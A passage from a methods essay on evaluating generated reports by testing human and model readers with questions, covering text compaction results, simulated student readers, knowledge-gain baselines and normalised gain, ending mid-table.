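Deleting words worked much better than deleting sentences. LLMLingua-2, the program in the third row of the table, scores every word without using any question and keeps the highest-scoring ones. When Yao and colleagues used the same scores to keep whole sentences, accuracy on hidden questions was 11.7 points lower and no better than with random sentences. LLMLingua-2 drops words such as "the" and "of" first, so it kept 48% of the meaningful words in the evidence, compared with 26% for random sentences. This explains part of its lead over random deletion. When Yao and colleagues adjusted for the share of meaningful words kept, the lead fell from 12.5 points to 7.3.

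The order reversed on two other collections. In one, made up of 792 articles on clinical trials, the questions were about whether a treatment made a significant difference. Choosing sentences for a known question beat LLMLingua-2 by 12.2 points on the hidden questions, although its texts were slightly longer. It helped even when the hidden questions relied on separate evidence, which Yao and colleagues had predicted would not happen. It kept 46% of that evidence, perhaps because sentences reporting trial results look alike.

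The other collection contained recorded customer-service sessions in which an AI agent needed exact order numbers and similar codes for later actions. Choosing sentences and other whole units for the known question beat random deletion by 22.3 points, while LLMLingua-2 showed no detected gain. Choosing whole units kept the code needed for 66% of the hidden questions, compared with 52% for LLMLingua-2. Text with scattered words missing can still convey a paragraph's gist, but it's much less useful to someone who needs an exact order number.

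### What carries over to generated answers

A high score on the questions that shaped a text is poor evidence of how well the text answers other questions. It also helps to separate held-out questions that overlap with the request from those that don't. If someone asks for a report on a reservoir's water supply, a question about its largest stream overlaps heavily, while one about fishing rights barely does. A writer that sticks closely to the request will do well on the stream question and badly on the fishing one, so the evaluator has to decide how much questions like the latter should count.

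The effects would probably differ in size for long generated answers. The known question in MultiRC is narrow, whereas a request for a four-page report is broad and should lead the writer to cover many possible questions. Shortening a text can only remove information, but a generated answer can add facts, explain them or get them wrong. The summaries are the closest comparison because a model wrote them in its own words, but they also condense a single paragraph.

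The advantage of deleting words may not apply to generated answers. The readers in this study were language models, and people might find a text without its small words tiring or ambiguous. A model that writes reports wouldn't normally produce such a text unless someone trained it to score well with model readers.

The random baseline also needs a substitute, because a new report has no source text to delete sentences from. One option is to have another model write a report of the same length on the general subject, without seeing the specific request. If the report under test doesn't score higher than this substitute on held-out questions, its good score on questions close to the request means little.

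### Remedies and their costs

Using several question authors reduces the influence of any one person's interests. If they work independently, the evaluator can also score the texts on each author's questions separately and distrust a ranking that changes from one author to the next. However, writing the questions is the most expensive part of the work, and each added author makes it more so. Tan and Guo also acknowledge that even their five experts couldn't think of every relevant question. Using several models as authors is cheaper, but they may all favor questions about single facts.

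Another remedy is to divide the questions into types, or strata, and state in advance how much each type counts:

$$V = \sum_k w_k V_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Here $V_k$ is the score on questions of type $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The weights are still a judgment, but anyone who disagrees can change them and recalculate. Sorting the questions reliably by type is harder. In *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments* (2025), at most 60% of the questions a model wrote required the kind of inference it had been asked for, so questions have to be sorted after they are written.

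Sorting questions into more categories isn't always better. Fensore and colleagues sorted questions in three ways, each with two, four and eight categories. Sorting by complexity revealed larger differences in a system's performance with eight categories than with four. Sorting by the type of answer, or by how closely the wording matched the source, worked best with four. Two annotators who applied the finest categories agreed only 29% of the time, so scores for those categories are unreliable.

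An evaluator who has a record of real users' questions can use it to set the weights. Suppose an exam has 90 numerical questions and 10 causal ones, but 30% of users' questions are numerical and 70% are causal. The evaluator can give the causal questions 70% of the weight, but the score then depends mostly on ten questions. With accuracy near 50%, the score's standard error is about 11 percentage points, the same as for a 20-question exam with the right proportions. Writing more causal questions is better if there is time.

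Reweighting also can't add questions that the exam lacks. In Kucia and Gawlik's study, 7.5% of the students' questions were about the academic calendar, but none of the generated ones were, so there were no generated questions on that topic to weight. Reweighting doesn't correct for differences within a type either. The search systems did worse on the students' questions even after Kucia and Gawlik controlled for topic.

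Real questions have their own problems. Nearly half of the students' questions had no single page that answered them, often because they needed live or personal information, so they couldn't be used to test search. The rest were so repetitive that a system that always returned the same five popular pages would have found the right one 54.5% of the time, matching the best search system. Records of use can also reflect the software as much as its users. In *Talk to Papers* (2020), 52% of the queries to a research-paper search tool were ones the tool had suggested.

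Using new questions in each round of evaluation stops developers from gradually tuning a writer to one fixed set. An accidental skew in one set also doesn't carry over to the next, though a skew in the procedure that produces the questions does. But every round then takes as much work as the first, and a higher score might only mean that the new questions are easier. To check for this, the evaluator can keep a few old texts and test readers on them again with the new questions.

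Reporting results by type takes the least extra work, since the evaluator already has the answers. For the two reservoir reports, the evaluator would publish all four percentages and add that A is better for people who ask mostly numerical questions and B for those who ask mostly causal ones. This may leave no overall winner, which is inconvenient for a leaderboard. Each type also has fewer questions than the whole exam, so with many types, some apparent differences will be due to chance.

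## Choosing a reader and checking that it reads like a person

Once the questions are ready, the evaluator chooses a reader. This can be a person, a language model instructed to answer as a person would, or several models whose scores the evaluator averages. If the text is for people, the best readers are people like its intended audience, but they cost far more than models and their scores vary more.

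### People, prompted models and pools of models

| Reader | Main cost | Noise | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Pay and recruitment for every new text | Large, because people differ in knowledge, care and memory | Anyone unlike the people who took part |
| One prompted model | Model calls | Small between runs, but the same errors recur | Forgetting, skimming, misreading and misplaced trust |
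| A pool of models | Several times as many calls | Somewhat smaller | The same human failings, and much of the variety among people |

A newcomer who reads four pages on a reservoir skims some paragraphs, misreads a sentence or two and soon forgets most of the figures. The test should capture these failures, because a well-organised report makes them less likely. But a model that answers with the whole report in its context can look up any figure, wherever the writer put it.

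People also believe false things they read. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a user study in which explanations from language models made people rely more on the models' answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. If a report on a famous dam gives the wrong opening date, a human reader will probably believe it, but a model that learned the right date in training may still answer correctly, in which case the error doesn't lower the report's score.

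The variation among people determines how many of them the evaluator needs. Suppose each person reads one writer's reports on half of the topics and another writer's on the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ points between the writers at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

people, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference from person to person. If $s$ is 15 points, a 10-point difference takes 18 people and a 5-point difference takes 71. In one of its studies, *KnowledgeGain* paid participants $120 for about six hours, so 71 people would cost about $8,500. *ReLay* (2026), which compared fixed and interactive plain-language summaries, had about 80% power with 50 participants.

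Models are too similar to each other for a pool of them to stand in for a population of readers. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) collected the sentences that people had highlighted for their own purposes in 120 web documents, and asked 18 models to rank each document's sentences by importance. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each person or model picked 14. Two people had 4.1 of these in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. After subtracting the overlap expected from sentence position and length, the people shared 0.6 sentences and the two models 2.8.

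Those two models were an unusually close pair, but the median pair still agreed 2.3 times as much as two people did. No model agreed with people detectably more than people agreed with each other. The models agreed with each other more than people did partly because of the method. The models had an instruction and the people didn't, and the researchers used each model's top choices but a random selection of each person's highlights. When they treated the two models' choices the same way as people's, the models' agreement fell from about five times the human level to three.

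Highlighting isn't the same as understanding, but if models notice the same things, they probably miss the same things too. Averaging then helps less than it would with independent readers. If each model's score for a text has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average over $m$ models has error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

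Averaging over five models reduces the variance by 80% if their errors are independent and by 40% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of models can reduce the variance by more than half.

### Why a strong model is a poor stand-in

A strong model can often answer a question without learning anything from the text, by using what it already knows or hints in the wording of the options. Even when given the text, a model may not use it as a person would. *SCOP* (2025) found that models sometimes answered reading questions correctly but chose the wrong sentences as support, which suggests they took a shortcut. GPT-4o did this over seven times as often on questions that required an inference as on questions that only required finding a fact.

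Telling the model to know less doesn't solve the problem. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models struggle to "unknow" facts that a persona shouldn't know. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) treated 21 models as a class of students and found that 54.6% of the questions were too easy for the models to show where real students struggle. Telling the models to answer at a lower level of ability didn't overcome this.

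Models also rarely answer "I do not know" instead of guessing. A person who moves from "I do not know" to the right answer has learned something from the text, but a model that guessed correctly before reading can't improve its answer.

Strong models can follow text that people find nearly unreadable. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite ten long passages as dense strings of abbreviations, symbols, emoji and words from several languages. University students answered fewer questions correctly from these versions than from the originals, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high. If a model like this is the reader, a report with a confusing structure might not score any lower.

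However, *The Order Effect* (2025) found that shuffling the input almost always made models less accurate. An evaluator can check a particular model by shuffling the paragraphs of a few reports and testing both people and the model on the original and shuffled versions. If people's scores drop and the model's don't, the model can't be used to judge organisation.

### What students learned in KnowledgeGain

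The May 2026 paper *KnowledgeGain* tested people first and then tried to build a simulated reader that matched them. Its human study compared news articles, abstracts and tweets, with 30 science and technology undergraduates and 30 research topics. Each topic had two true-or-false and four multiple-choice questions, for a total of 180.

Students answered the questions on a topic, read one text about it and answered the same questions again without looking back. The study had a crossover design, in which three groups of ten students took the formats in different orders:

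| Group | Topics 1–10 | Topics 11–20 | Topics 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | News | Abstract | Tweet |
| 2 | Abstract | Tweet | News |
| 3 | Tweet | News | Abstract |

Each student read all three formats but never read about the same topic twice, and each topic appeared in all three formats. This prevents a format from scoring well just because it had the easiest topics or the best students. The average scores, in percent, were:

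| Format | Before reading | After reading | Gain | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.7 | 80.3 | 58.6 | 168 seconds |
| Abstract | 21.2 | 75.2 | 54.0 | 92 seconds |
| Tweet | 21.8 | 48.6 | 26.7 | 36 seconds |

The difference in gain between news and abstracts was not significant. Dividing the gain by reading time reverses the order, giving about 21 points a minute for news, 35 for abstracts and 44 for tweets. An evaluator whose audience has little time might therefore rank the formats differently. People without a scientific education might also find the abstracts much harder than these students did.

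### Building the simulated reader

The simulator in *KnowledgeGain* uses gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and works as follows:

1. The researchers sorted the students into five personas by how they had answered. Out of every 30 simulated readers, 8 often abstain, 8 cautiously keep only the gist, 7 are average gist readers, 3 guess confidently, and 4 become overconfident after reading and get details wrong.
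2. Before reading, the model states, in its persona, whether the subject of the question is familiar. If it isn't, the simulator records "I do not know".
3. The model then reads the text and writes two short versions of what the reader might remember, with a probability for each. The simulator picks one at random according to those probabilities and takes the text away, so the model has to answer from this memory trace. For tweets, there is an extra check that records "I do not know" if the tweet gives no clear evidence.
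4. The model gives a probability for each option, including "I do not know", and the simulator draws one answer at random. If the model gives 60% to the north stream, the simulated reader picks it about six times in ten.
5. The researchers adjust the simulator's settings until its shares of correct, wrong and "I do not know" answers are as close as possible to the students' shares.

The second step relies on the model to report what its persona knows. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) calls this kind of check circular, because the simulation under test also produces the report. The simulator still knew more than the students did before reading.

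For the last step, the researchers measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

Here $k$ runs over the three outcomes, $P_k$ is the share of students' answers with that outcome, and $Q_k$ is the same share for the simulator. The divergence is zero if the shares match. It becomes very large if the simulator almost never gives a kind of answer that students often give.

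The researchers also ran an ablation, which tests a system with some of its parts missing to show what each part contributes. They started with a model that simply answered the questions and added one part at a time:

| Reader | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" | Overall divergence | Correlation with human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% | | |
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% | 4.95 | −0.06 |
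| + personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% | 4.90 | −0.04 |
| + memory trace | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | 4.61 | 0.07 |
| + "I do not know" option | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| + stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.02 | 0.26 |

Personas alone changed almost nothing. The memory trace made the model less accurate, but the model still never answered "I do not know" until it had an explicit option to do so. This caused most of the initial divergence of 4.95. The formula would give infinity if the model's share of "I do not know" answers were exactly zero, but replacing the zero with one in a billion reproduces the published 4.95, of which the "I do not know" term contributes 4.65.

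Stated probabilities reduced the overall divergence from 0.38 to 0.02 but did not improve the correlation with human gain. This is possible because the overall divergence depends only on the three percentages in each row. Suppose people gain 60 points from report A and 40 from report B, while a simulator that starts at the same level gains 40 from A and 60 from B. Across both reports, the simulator could match people's share of each outcome exactly, for a divergence of zero, and still rank the reports in the wrong order. When the researchers compared the shares question by question, the divergence fell only from 5.10 to 1.93.

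Errors in opposite directions may also cancel out in the overall figure. The students' 35.2% is exactly the average of their scores before and after reading tweets, which suggests that the ablation covered only tweets. For the full simulator, the divergence was 0.09 before reading, when it had too much prior knowledge, and 0.12 after tweets, when it abstained too often. The divergence was much lower for news (0.02) and abstracts (0.01), so the correlation of 0.26 may not apply to those formats.

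In a later test of two news generators, the same one scored higher on normalised gain (the gain as a share of the largest possible gain) whether measured with the simulator or with people, but the simulator's results for individual topics again correlated only weakly with people's results. The researchers use the simulator to screen articles during development and still rely on people for final results.

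Models that simulate opinions can also match people's scores more closely without matching their rankings more closely. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' ratings of feedback on biology answers with those of 321 Japanese high-school students. Giving the models information about students' personalities brought all six models' average ratings closer to the students'. But it made the rankings less accurate for three of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rank correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.10.

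### Simulated fifth-graders

A much larger study, Balog and Bakken's *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), reached similar conclusions. It used 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to questions about short texts. Balog and Bakken asked six models to answer the same questions as a typical fifth-grader would, and told them that the pupil might not always be right.

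They then compared the distribution of individual scores with that of half the pupils, who averaged 68.7%. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

| Reader | Average score | Divergence from the pupils |
|---|---|---|
| The other half of the pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| Six models told to act as fifth-graders | 95.6–98.5% | 0.634–0.773 |

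Random guessing matched the pupils' scores more closely than any of the models did. Guessers scored far too low on average, but their scores were spread out and overlapped with those of weaker pupils, while nearly all of the models' scores were close to 100%. More capable models also did worse, with GPT-5.4 having a divergence of 0.732, compared with 0.646 for the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Balog and Bakken then limited the models' memory. In one version, the model wrote down at most four facts from the text, a limit based on research on human working memory, and then answered from those facts alone. This reduced the divergence to between 0.086 and 0.188. Keeping random facts worked about as well as letting the model choose the most important ones, so most of the improvement came from the limit.

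The simulated pupils still struggled with different questions from the real ones. When the real pupils were split into two halves, the difficulty of each question in one half had a correlation of 0.895 with its difficulty in the other. For models with four remembered facts, the correlation with real pupils was between 0.22 and 0.38. Random guessing reached 0.41, presumably because the formats that are hardest to guess are also hard for pupils. In another version, the model saw the question first and picked two relevant facts from the text. This raised the correlation to as much as 0.455, but average scores were still more than 20 points too high.

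Even with limited memory, the model picks out and paraphrases facts more reliably than a ten-year-old, who may remember an irrelevant detail or misremember the relevant one.

The best results for simulated students come from mathematics. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had ten open models play whole classes of American pupils of varying skill. The best correlations with the real share of correct answers were 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Gemma models simulated pupils better than Llama and Qwen models that were stronger at mathematics.

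But a weaker model is not always a better choice. Llama 3 8B solved fewer of the questions by itself than Qwen2.5 32B did (81% against 93%), yet its correlations with real pupils were lower in every grade. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) suggests that a useful simulated examinee must be competent enough for its errors to be meaningful, but still make enough errors to distinguish easy questions from hard ones. The correlations in that paper were too low to justify replacing tests on people.

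These correlations also measure how well a simulator predicts which questions are hard. An evaluator of long answers needs to know which texts teach readers more, and a simulator that predicts difficulty well could still be bad at judging that.

### When a model is enough and when people are needed

The choice of reader depends first on who will use the text. If one AI agent writes notes for another, the right reader is the model that will use those notes, and the failings of human readers don't matter.

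If the text is for people, a model is usually enough to check whether it contains the answers, screen early drafts or detect large differences between writers. The model shouldn't be able to answer the questions without the text. *Inferential Question Answering* (2026) used three readers from different model families after checking that none could answer without it.

People need to read at least a sample when the competing texts contain much the same facts but differ in order, length or clarity, when the audience has to remember the text later, or when a false statement could do harm.

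The evaluator can use the same sample to test whether a model could replace people for the remaining texts. This involves calculating each text's gain for people and for the model, then correlating the two. The correlation between the gains of two random groups of the people gives a standard for comparison. *LitArc-Bench* (2026), which collects readers' emotional responses to stories, sets a similar standard by comparing each reader with the others. A model that correlates with people at 0.45 is doing well if the two groups correlate at only 0.5. But if the groups correlate at 0.9, a model at 0.26 is not a substitute for people, even if its average score is exactly right. A simulator fitted to one set of people should be checked this way on others.

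To test whether a ranking depends on the family of the reader, the evaluator can:

1. Keep the texts, questions and instructions the same, and run the test with models from at least three developers.
2. Rank the writers separately for each reader before averaging anything, since an average can hide disagreement.
3. Resample the texts and questions many times to see which differences are larger than chance would produce.
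4. Report an order only where the readers agree, and treat the other writers as tied.

Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative World Model*, ran this test with readers from two model families, on systems that retrieve information from long novels. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the reader, their system scored 90% and its closest competitor 57%. They repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro because Anthropic models had also checked the questions, and the ranking stayed the same. With a lead that large, the ranking would probably be the same for most other readers.

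Smaller differences are less reliable. Zhu and colleagues had six models compress the same passages into their dense shorthand, and tested how well different models could answer 214 questions from the results. The percentages of correct answers for three of the readers were:

| Reader | GPT's text | Claude's text | Gemini's text | DeepSeek's text | Qwen's text | Kimi's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
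| GPT | 92.5 | 90.7 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| Gemini | 93.5 | 93.0 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek | 90.2 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 69.6 |

All three readers scored highest on the texts by GPT and Claude and lowest on Kimi's. With GPT as the reader, DeepSeek's text beat Qwen's by 15 questions, but with DeepSeek as the reader, Qwen's won by two. The evaluator should therefore not rank either of those two above the other. The results that held for all three readers apply only to model readers, since students had trouble understanding this kind of shorthand.

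## Subtracting what the reader already knew

A reader's score after reading depends partly on what the reader already knew or could guess. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six language models lists of facts unrelated to the questions and let them use their own knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.551 on the questions they could answer unaided and 0.006 on the others. An evaluator who saw only the 0.551 might conclude that the facts had helped.

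A wrong belief has the opposite effect and can make a good text look bad. Suppose most residents of the town think the mill stream supplies the reservoir, because they walk past it every day. Only 10% of them correctly name the north stream before reading report A, and 55% do afterwards. Newcomers, who guess among three streams, go from 33% to 65% with report B. Report B has the higher final score, but report A produced the larger gain, 45 points against 32. Some residents may also be so sure of the mill stream that they dismiss report A, and subtracting their earlier score won't show that the report was right.

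The "I do not know" option in *KnowledgeGain* helps distinguish readers who had no answer from those who believed a wrong one.

### Gain and normalised gain

Let $S_0$ be the baseline, $S_1$ the score after reading, and $S_{\max}$ the highest possible score. The gain $G$ and the normalised gain $g$ are:

$$G = S_1 - S_0, \qquad g = \frac{S_1 - S_0}{S_{\max} - S_0}$$

For accuracy, $S_{\max}$ is 1. (With logarithmic scores, the gain can be expressed in bits.) *KnowledgeGain* takes normalised gain from Richard Hake's 1998 survey of about 6,000 physics students. The two measures can disagree:

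| | Before reading | After reading | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Text B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Text A leads on final accuracy and normalised gain, while Text B leads on gain. B added three times as many correct answers as A, but A supplied a larger share of what its readers lacked. Final accuracy is the natural choice if all that matters is how well informed readers end up. Normalised gain partly accounts for A's readers having little left to learn, but it treats the last few questions they had left as no harder than the rest.

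The measures disagree only because the baselines differ. If both texts have the same readers and questions, $S_0$ is a constant, so the gain subtracts the same number from both final scores and the normalised gain then divides both results by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. If both texts had started from 0.30, A would lead on all three measures, with a gain of 0.60 and a normalised gain of 0.86. An evaluator who assigns readers at random can therefore rank two texts on one topic without a baseline, but needs one to measure how much the readers learned.

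Averaging over topics can bring the disagreement back even when the baselines are the same for both writers. In this example, readers start at 0.80 on the first topic and 0.20 on the second:

| | First topic, after | Second topic, after | Mean accuracy | Mean gain | Mean normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer C | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.175 | 0.500 |
| Writer D | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.375 |

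Writer C wins on normalised gain because each point on the familiar topic counts four times as much as a point on the other. If the evaluator averages the scores first and then normalises once, C gets 0.35 and D gets 0.45, so D wins on every measure.

The choice between gain and normalised gain mattered in *KnowledgeGain*, whose second human study compared two news generators. Readers' average scores rose from 0.424 to 0.881 with one generator and from 0.410 to 0.855 with the other. The difference in gain was 0.011 and not significant (p = 0.695), but the difference in normalised gain was 0.058 and just significant (p = 0.048). Normalising the overall averages instead would give a difference of about 0.04. The paper introduces normalised gain as a robustness check but later treats it as the main measure of human learning. It's safer to choose the measure before seeing the results.

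Normalised gain is also unstable when readers already know nearly everything. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 gives a gain of −1, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 gives only 0.11, so a few well-informed readers can dominate an average. If a reader starts with a perfect score, the measure is undefined.

In its favour, normalised gain is less sensitive to guessing. Suppose a reader knows a share $\kappa$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random among $m$ options. The score is then $S = \kappa + (1-\kappa)/m$, and substituting this into the formula gives:

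$$g = \frac{\kappa_1 - \kappa_0}{1 - \kappa_0}$$

The normalised gain does not depend on the number of options. For example, a reader who knows 20% of the answers to a true-or-false test before reading and 60% afterwards, and guesses the rest, would score 0.60 and then 0.80 on average. The gain of 0.20 is half of what the reader learned, but the normalised gain is 0.50 with or without the guesses. This no longer holds if readers have misconceptions, because they then do worse than chance on some questions.

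### Four ways to obtain a baseline

| Baseline | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The same people before reading | Cancels differences between people | The questions show them what to look for |
| A separate group without the text | No hints | Needs many more people |
| A blank text | Cheap with model readers | Instructions about using the text may distort it |
| An unrelated text of equal length | Controls for effort and length | May stop a model from using what it knows |

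Testing the same people before and after reading measures the gain much more precisely than testing separate groups. If scores vary equally before and after reading and have a correlation of 0.6, a study with separate groups needs five times as many people for the same precision. But after trying to say which stream supplies the most water, a newcomer will look for the streams and skim the history of the dam. This raises the score after reading and probably reduces the advantage of a well-organised report, since the reader is now searching for particular facts.

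The pre-test in *KnowledgeGain* may therefore have made the students' gains larger than ordinary readers' would be. Comparisons between formats are less affected because everyone took the pre-test. Still, knowing what to look for may help more with a long article than with a tweet.

Each person can answer half of the questions before reading and the other half afterwards, with the halves swapped for other people, so that nobody sees a question twice. The first half still hints at what kind of question to expect. To measure the effect of the pre-test, researchers can skip it for a random half of the readers. If those readers score lower after reading than the others, the difference is the effect of the pre-test. Pfafflin avoided a pre-test by using engineers who had read no translation as the baseline.

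A model reader retains nothing between calls, so it can take the test first without the text and then with it. The comparison can mislead if the two prompts differ in more than the text. When Canedo supplied no facts, models scored 0.299 if they were allowed to use their own knowledge and 0.035 if they had to use "only the provided facts". In an early version of the study, only the models that received facts had the strict instruction, and correct facts appeared to lower scores by 0.338 on questions that required four steps of reasoning. When both conditions had the strict instruction, the facts raised those scores by 0.147, though this wasn't statistically significant with 12 questions. Canedo retracted the original finding.

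Using the same strict instructions in both conditions makes the comparison fair, but we then learn little from the baseline about what the models know. A score near zero shows that they decline to answer when they have nothing to read. They might still use their own knowledge when a text touches on the subject. To measure prior knowledge, the evaluator should let the models use it in both conditions.

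For human readers, an unrelated text takes up the same time and attention as the real one, but it may keep models from using what they already know. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a test of six models in which adding an unrelated passage made them disregard answers they knew in over 60% of cases. That would make the baseline score too low and the measured gain too high. Canedo found a smaller and less consistent effect. The average score was 0.068 lower with unrelated facts than with none, but two of the six models scored higher, and the prompts differed slightly. Running one baseline with an unrelated text and another with no text shows whether a particular reader is affected.

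Any baseline is better than none when the questions are easy to guess. In Yao and colleagues' tests on long conversations, a second reader scored 83.8% with a shortened conversation and 85.1% without any of the conversation.

### Telling readers to ignore what they know

Band and colleagues told both human and simulated readers to ignore their background knowledge, because they wanted to study users who rely heavily on the model's text. Other researchers have since tested such instructions and found that models only partly obey them.

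In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to forecast events from 2023 to 2025 using only knowledge from before 2023. If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have forecast events covered by their training data no better than later ones. It closed 48% of the gap in forecasting performance between the two groups of events.

The later events might have been harder to forecast, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, had an error of 0.204. On events that neither model had seen, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse. Over 98% of the models' reasoning didn't refer to anything after the cutoff, so reading it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

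Indirect knowledge is especially hard to suppress. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) told models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The models changed their answers as instructed about 82.5% of the time when the question asked directly for a later fact, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came later.

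Models trained to reason at length did much better on the indirect questions, at 48% to 72%, whereas Li and colleagues found that such models leaked more than others. The tasks may explain the difference, because working out what someone in 2018 would have expected takes reasoning, while any trace of the real outcome improves a forecast's score.

Asking the reader whether it knows something doesn't work as a check either. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, two models playing people who had never heard of certain real products, substances and organisations always said they didn't know them. But in a larger test, five models playing such people rated the real items with good reputations 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented items with similar names, though part of that gap could come from how the names sound. Similarly, in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language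 Models* (2026), most of the open-weight models tested could identify what a character perceives, but in most replies the models used information the character couldn't have.

Models seem to follow instructions to ignore what they know better when they can decline to answer, as in Canedo's strict condition. A reader that must give a probability for every option can't decline, and its knowledge can still shift those probabilities. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes a prompt that reduces the use of later knowledge but can't guarantee that the model forgets it. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) instead trains models on text with anonymised names so that they learn fewer facts. These models can still learn facts from descriptions, or from names that the anonymising software missed.

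### Other controls

Requiring a quoted passage exposes answers that have no basis in the text. A program can check that the quotation is real, but a person must still judge whether it supports the answer. A reader may also recall the answer first and then look for a sentence to match it. Canedo scored answers and citations separately and found that one could change without the other. Replacing the surrounding facts with irrelevant ones left answer accuracy unchanged but lowered the share of citations that matched the supplied facts from 91.4% to 88.8%.

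Readers can't already know **invented facts**, but these only suit tasks where the writer works from a supplied source. A request for a report on an imaginary reservoir, for example, has to include the facts about it. Inventions also need checking. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* discarded 697 of its 1,158 made-up names because at least one model marked them as familiar.

**Very recent facts** work for ordinary requests if the writer can search for them. They must be newer than the training data of every reader in the comparison, so each new model requires newer facts. Readers may also guess some of them from older knowledge, so a baseline is still necessary.

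**Dropping questions that readers already answer correctly** is simple but creates a bias. Suppose people who know nothing about the subject take a test with four choices per question and get 25% right by luck. The evaluator drops those questions, so the baseline score on the rest is zero. If they then read a blank page and guess again, they get about 25% of the remaining questions right and appear to have learned something. Using one test to select the questions and another to measure the baseline avoids this. The remaining questions will still tend to be obscure, and the evaluator can't use them to detect whether readers gave up correct answers after reading a misleading text.

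### Checking answers against the text

Subtracting a baseline corrects the overall score but doesn't show which answers the text supports. Yao and colleagues examined this in an October 2026 study of compaction using FEVER, a collection of true and false claims with the relevant evidence marked in each document. They cut 200 documents to a quarter of their sentences, either by choosing sentences for one known claim or by deleting sentences at random. The model gpt-6-luna then classified 5,433 other claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

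They scored the answers in two ways. The first counted an answer as correct if it matched the claim's label for the full document. The second counted an answer as correct if it matched what the shortened text supported, which was the same label if all of the evidence remained and "not enough info" if none did. The second method excluded claims with only part of their evidence remaining.

| Scored against | Chosen sentences | Random deletion | Difference in points (95% interval) |
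|---|---|---|---|
| The full document's label | 62.2% | 37.1% | +25.2 (19.9 to 30.8) |
| What the shortened text supports | 83.3% | 84.3% | −1.0 (−3.9 to 2.2) |

Choosing sentences was far better than taking random ones by the first measure, but the study detected no gain by the second. When all of the evidence for a claim was gone, the model correctly reported this 75% of the time with chosen sentences and 81% with random ones. In the remaining cases it picked a label anyway, which counted as correct under the first measure whenever it happened to be right.

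The chosen sentences may still have been more informative. They kept 58% of the words in the other claims' evidence, compared with 24% for random deletion, which accounts for at least some of the 25 points. The second measure gives equal weight to claims that the text supports, refutes or leaves undecided, so keeping more evidence doesn't in itself raise the score. It tests whether the reader's answers fit the text, so a reader who correctly answered "not enough info" to every question about an empty page would pass.

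Texts with scattered words deleted are harder to assess. LLMLingua-2's texts beat random sentence deletion by 21 points when the model only judged whether each claim was supported. But the model called 56% of true claims supported when no more than a fifth of the meaningful words in their evidence remained, compared with 27% after random sentence deletion. The remaining words may have conveyed enough, or they may have cued knowledge the model already had. Yao and colleagues couldn't tell which, because almost every claim had lost only part of its evidence.

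A generated report can also support a wrong answer, which rarely happens with a text made by deleting sentences from an accurate document. If a reader repeats a wrong figure from the report, the answer is supported but incorrect. The evaluator should therefore credit the report only for answers that are both correct and supported by its text.

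## Scoring the reader's answers

Counting correct answers ignores how sure the reader was of each one. Suppose a writer is right 70% of the time about which of two streams supplied more of a reservoir's water in a given year. Text A states its claims as certain, so the reader gives them a probability of 0.99. Text B says that each claim has about a 70% chance of being right, and the reader forecasts 0.70. Both readers pick the same answers, but scores that use their probabilities separate them:

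| | Reader's forecast | Accuracy | Expected log score | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
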